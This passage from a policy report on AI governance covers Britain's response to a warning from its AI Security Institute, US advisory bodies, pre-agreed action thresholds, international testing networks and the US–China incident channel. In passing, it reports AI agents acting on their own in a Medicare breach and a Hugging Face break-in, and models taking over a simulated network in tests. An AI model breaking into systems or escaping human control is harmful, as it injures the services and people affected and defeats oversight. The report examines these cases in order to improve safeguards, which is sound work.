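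Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from better detection, since the NCSC issued guidance on such attacks the same month. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better routine security might therefore have stopped the attack on DWP even if AI was involved.

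If people used AI tools to attack DWP, the attack is evidence about misuse, but AISI's letter was mainly about losing control of AI. The attack would support the letter's forecast more directly only if investigators found that an AI agent had acted on its own, as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare breach.

### What Burnham decided and what he announced

Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed four international guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Under the first three, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The fourth is that the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors. An inspector could check compliance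 with the first three, at least in part, but the fourth is a goal rather than a rule.

| Step | What Burnham did | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Created it | Ministers discussing AI under his chairmanship |
| Investigation of the DWP attack | Ordered it, with an expert-led review | Finding the cause and the lessons for other departments |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | Asked Britain's top civil servant to commission it | A "rapid" review, with no published deadline |
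| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promised it | A review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services |
| International safety standards | Promised details from AISI before the next G20 meeting | A text for other governments to discuss |
| Four guardrails | Proposed them | Nothing until other governments agree |
| Openness from developers | Asked for it | Nothing, because companies can refuse |

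None of these steps restricts what a company can do. Even with the amendment, a department such as DWP might not have to meet the bill's 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argues that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

The letter's effect is also hard to judge. It is dated Sunday, but Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before, and he had been talking to AISI for several days. The letter may have persuaded him, or it may have recorded advice he had already accepted. He ordered the investigation and the defence reviews in response to the attack on DWP, and might have done so even if he had never heard from AISI.

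The prime minister had already shown some interest in September, when he said that giving the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. It would be a harder test of that interest if AISI advised him to delay a popular model or to spend money that another department wanted.

### How advice reaches the American president

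AISI's chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister, so its findings can reach the top of government quickly. The American testing centre has no such link and, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, had no role in President Trump's June 2026 order on AI. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift, with the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a central figure in the response to AI security. Trump also takes advice on AI from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He may therefore have to weigh a tester's warning against advice from someone whose company profits from faster AI development.

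The Super Intelligence Force could give findings a clearer route to the people who decide. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the tech industry. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days for its recommendations from that meeting. That would make them due on 12 February 2027, 11 days later than if the count began at the announcement.

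The US AI task force set up three committees. One will design a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The others deal with critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

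In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. In July the government had said it would bring AI developers together with hospitals, banks and other essential services to share information about software weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). These bodies could get warnings to more of the people who need them, but they could also repeat the mistake made in Hawaii if each assumes another is dealing with a warning.

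The Force's mission may affect which warnings it takes seriously. Trump asked it to keep America in the lead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help America deal with AI's risks. Being first may help with threats from China, but a finding that an American model is unsafe to release would conflict with the Force's main goal. David Sacks, who will lead the risk study, has argued that strict state rules endanger America's lead. Officials who expect the main danger to come from abroad may dismiss evidence of danger at home.

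### Deciding in advance

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the American government build three capacities. Situational awareness means noticing and understanding new AI risks. Policy agility means being able to change the rules quickly when risks appear. Incident response means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Each should help the others. For example, lessons from an incident can show officials what to look for next. To improve situational awareness, the report recommends having a plan ready to make testing and information-sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fail.

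AISI gives Britain strong situational awareness by international standards, but the DWP case shows little policy agility, since the main legal change Burnham offered was a review. To improve agility, Egan and colleagues suggest drawing up contingency plans for different AI risks, so that the government can act faster if one appears. Ministers can then argue about costs before they are under pressure.

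A stronger version sets a threshold that triggers action automatically. In July 2020 forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh crossed a threshold that aid agencies had agreed in advance, and the United Nations released about $5m before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that households that received cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

A threshold is only as useful as the measure it relies on. In 1991 Congress required regulators to step in when a bank's capital fell below set levels, and in most cases to close the bank soon after it fell below the lowest. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that these rules had done little to prevent large losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital often fell only after other signs of trouble had appeared.

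For AI, ministers could agree that if any model takes over AISI's Zero Energy network in more than half of its runs, the cabinet committee must meet within three days and every department must test its backups within two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time, would have triggered both steps. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the result might be a false alarm for a well-guarded department, but testing backups takes little effort and is useful anyway. A more disruptive step, such as blocking a release, should need stronger evidence, for example from a second test against a defended network.

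A government could still raise the threshold as soon as a model approached it, much like Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Ministers would find that harder to do quietly if the threshold were in law or they had to explain the change to Parliament.

### Exercises and risk registers

Exercises let officials practise before a crisis. Egan and colleagues recommend holding them regularly with government, companies and nonprofits, and reviewing each real incident afterwards. An exercise could begin with an uncertain message late one evening and require ministers to decide by morning which services to switch off. Participants would quickly find out whether anyone knew who could give the order.

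But governments don't always fix the weaknesses they find. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight of the 22 detailed recommendations. It did not publish the report until October 2020. An AI exercise needs a named official responsible for fixing each weakness it finds and a date on which Parliament will ask about each fix.

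Risk registers have a similar weakness, because officials may prepare for only one form of a listed danger. Britain's National Risk Register, which rates dangers by likelihood and harm, ranked a pandemic near the top for years, but officials had planned mostly for influenza and were badly prepared for a coronavirus. A register can keep AI on a new minister's agenda after an election, but it can mislead if it reduces AI to a single scenario, because hospitals would prepare very differently for an engineered virus and for an AI agent that attacks their computers.

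### A right to publish and a duty to reply

Burnham chose to publish AISI's letter, but another prime minister might keep such a letter private. As part of a government department, AISI has no legal right to publish a warning against ministers' wishes. Egan and colleagues propose regular reports to Congress on emerging AI risks, but the officials who advise the president would write them.

The British government already has two arrangements that AISI could copy. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that a department's top official considers poor value, the official can insist on a written order. The department normally publishes the order, so everyone can see that the decision was the minister's. The Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, reports to Parliament every year on Britain's progress in cutting emissions, and the government has a legal duty to reply.

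AISI could have a similar right to publish serious warnings, and the law could give ministers 30 days to accept its advice or explain why they won't. Ministers might then share less with AISI, and its directors might exaggerate to get attention or soften a warning to avoid a public row. A published warning could also help attackers if it described an unfixed weakness. AISI could give the technical details to a parliamentary committee in private and publish only its conclusion, its level of confidence and its advice to ministers.

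## Governments that host no leading developer

Most governments have no testing institute as strong as AISI and no frontier developer subject to their laws. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other governments have to protect their people from systems built under foreign law.

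In June 2026, governments that host no leading developer found out how little control they have over access to AI models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July.

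These governments therefore depend on others. They can lose access to a model they rely on, and a model they have never heard of can harm them, as happened to Australia in the Medicare breach.

### What a state can do alone

Any government can test models that are already public. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after its launch. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A small state could run similar tests with AISI's free software, but it would need skilled staff, and attackers could already be using the model by the time it was tested.

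A government that hosts no leading developer can also defend its own infrastructure without anyone's permission. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack on its government, before AI agents could carry out such attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

A state can set conditions for selling AI in its market, but a small market gives it little leverage. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50bn, of which $100m (0.2%) comes from one country. If complying with that country's rules costs $150m a year, the developer will leave. The same rules would be worth following in a bloc that provides $7.5bn (15%) of its revenue. A small state can avoid this problem by accepting the reports that developers already write for the European Union, which adds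 almost nothing to their costs.

Recording incidents costs little money, but few countries do it well. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed confidential reporting systems.

Governments that host no leading developer need help from others to get access to models before release, learn about internal deployment, and influence how developers build their models. Even a state with a good institute can't count on getting access before release. Anthropic gave no institute outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*.

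### Shared scientific reports

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition lists China among these countries, but not the United States. The experts comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

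The report gives small states a free review of the evidence, which they could not afford to carry out themselves. However, it is based mostly on published research, so it can't cover what companies keep secret. It also makes no policy recommendations, so each government has to work out what the findings mean for its own hospitals and banks.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its 40 members come from every region. The United States and one other country voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel's first report, released in July, covered subjects from security to farming and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs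 the panel. To avoid duplicating the panel's work, the safety report now concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities.

Sceptics expect such reports to settle on the weakest claim everyone can accept, and climate science gives them some support. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the panel considered the published research too limited to estimate it. Anyone who read only the range could easily have underestimated the danger.

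Governments have no such veto over the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel has also already been blunt, in its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

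The brief came out about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which is fast for a UN body. But METR had already published the brief's main figures, such as the 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so governments learned more from it about what the incident meant than about what had happened.

### Shared tests

Institutes can also share tests and results. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Many belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under a different name. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) counts the network among the most tangible results of the AI summits.

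In 2025, members of the network published joint tests of two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. An institute in London or Washington could easily have missed this, so even a small member can contribute something new. But no member has to share anything, and a developer can forbid an institute from sharing what it learned about an unreleased model.

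On 30 November, Burnham also opened AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement did not specify whether AISI would train foreign staff, test models for other governments or send them its results. Training would be the easiest to offer. Results on unreleased models would be more valuable, but AISI gets those models only if developers agree and the US government doesn't object. A country that relied on AISI would therefore depend on both as well.

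Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. Suppose each institute has a 2% chance a year of losing a secret file, independently of the others. If ten institutes hold the file, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is 18%, and with thirty it is 45%. But most governments don't need the whole file. A hospital has to know which weakness to fix, but not how the model found it. AISI could let a few foreign experts read the full results in London and send everyone else the conclusion and the recommended defence.

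### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

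In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), includes only Xi's more general statement that AI should remain under human control.

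In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. The American reporting requirement still has no penalty for companies that don't comply. Another analyst, Kyle Chan, expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. It would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Even if it had, nothing in the published texts requires either country to warn a third country.

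Rivals also have good reasons to hide their accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation two days later. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

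Five months after Chernobyl, when it was clear that neighbours could detect a large accident, the Soviet Union signed a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A country may also give a warning out of self-interest. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would want to explain before Beijing took it for an act of war. Governments are therefore most likely to be candid when the victim would find out anyway, and least likely when an accident stays inside a company. It is harder to hide an accident from a small state that can detect attacks on its own networks.

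| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Who can refuse | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Experts, some nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations | Reviews of the evidence | Companies can withhold unpublished data | Two full editions |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assessments for every UN member | Companies can withhold unpublished data | A preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in |
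| Network of state institutes | Institutes from several countries, without China | Test methods and some results | Any member, and developers for unreleased models | Joint tests, including one in ten languages |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Warnings of serious incidents | Either government | An agreement, with no public rules for sending alerts |
| AISI's offer | AISI and countries that accept | Expertise, on terms not yet public | AISI, and developers for unreleased models | An announcement |

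### The Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would rest on his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

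Openness and independent checks matter most to a state without a developer, because it could learn through them about models used only inside foreign companies. But the wording "Governments and the public are told about the risks" is vague. It might mean that a developer has to warn every country its agents have harmed, or that it informs only its own government, which would then decide whom to tell. The first requirement would have helped Australia, but the second might not have.

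The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) found no language of race or rivalry about AI in 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. That is encouraging, but governments can avoid such language without changing what they do, and the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding.

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to the Associated Press. Yet he has agreed to the incident channel, and he reportedly said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). His government seems more willing to make narrow promises to a powerful rival than to accept common rules. A duty to report serious incidents is therefore more likely to get into the compact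 than a right for foreign experts to inspect American companies.

Smaller countries can also start without the United States or China. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body with a registry of security incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The 22 countries would need treaties or laws to make foreign developers report to such a registry, but they could begin by pooling reports of incidents on their own territory.

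Companies have offered less. On 4 December King Charles hosted Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are not meant to prescribe regulation. They also don't oblige any company to give a government information or access.

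### Building alone or together

Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly every state lacks the means to escape its dependence by building its own frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3bn to $5bn. The European Union plans four or five clusters of about that size, while xAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148bn in AI since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and has had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

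A state that can afford an eighth of the computing power behind today's best model would do better to download a freely available model than to train its own. The best freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To match today's best model by training its own, the state would have to wait two years, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months and the state would need three halvings.

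The paper therefore recommends running downloaded or licensed models on computers inside the country, which it roughly estimates would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also advises governments to keep their own copies, because the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The paper is a draft and has not been peer reviewed. Following its advice would protect a country against another cut-off like the one in June. But a government can't learn what a foreign developer is doing with an unreleased model by owning a model itself, even a frontier one.

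Small states need partners to afford a capable testing team. Suppose such a team costs $30m a year. Ten countries that each spent $3m alone would get ten weak teams, but together they could pay for a good one. Developers would also find it harder to turn away a team that represented ten markets.

Some people want to go further and create a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted the many competing descriptions of this idea into five concepts. A joint testing team would be much easier to agree on than a joint frontier developer, because it would cost millions rather than billions and its members wouldn't have to divide profits.

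Pooling has its own risks. If the joint team makes a mistake, all ten governments may act on it, and in a crisis the host country might put itself first. Europe built its Galileo navigation satellites partly because the United States, a close ally, could deny it the use of GPS. Each member should therefore keep a few specialists at home who can check the joint team's work.

### What a small state should fund first

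A small state should first make sure that a warning reaches someone who can act on it. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, staff were checking the inbox only once a day. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. At $100,000 a person, two such posts would cost roughly $1m a year. The same staff could record incidents at home and exchange warnings with neighbouring countries.

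Most of the money should then go to backups, software updates and monitoring for hospitals, power companies and payment systems. These measures help no matter which country the model comes from.

The next step is a small team of specialists. Eight people and some computing time might cost $2m a year. The team could explain foreign institutes' findings to ministers and test public models in local languages and on copies of the country's own systems. The country could also offer the team's results in exchange for those of other institutes.

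Governments that host no leading developer can usually wait to invest in domestic computers for running AI models. But a country whose essential services already depend on a foreign model needs a fallback sooner. For some services, the cheapest fallback may be staff who still know how to do the work without AI.
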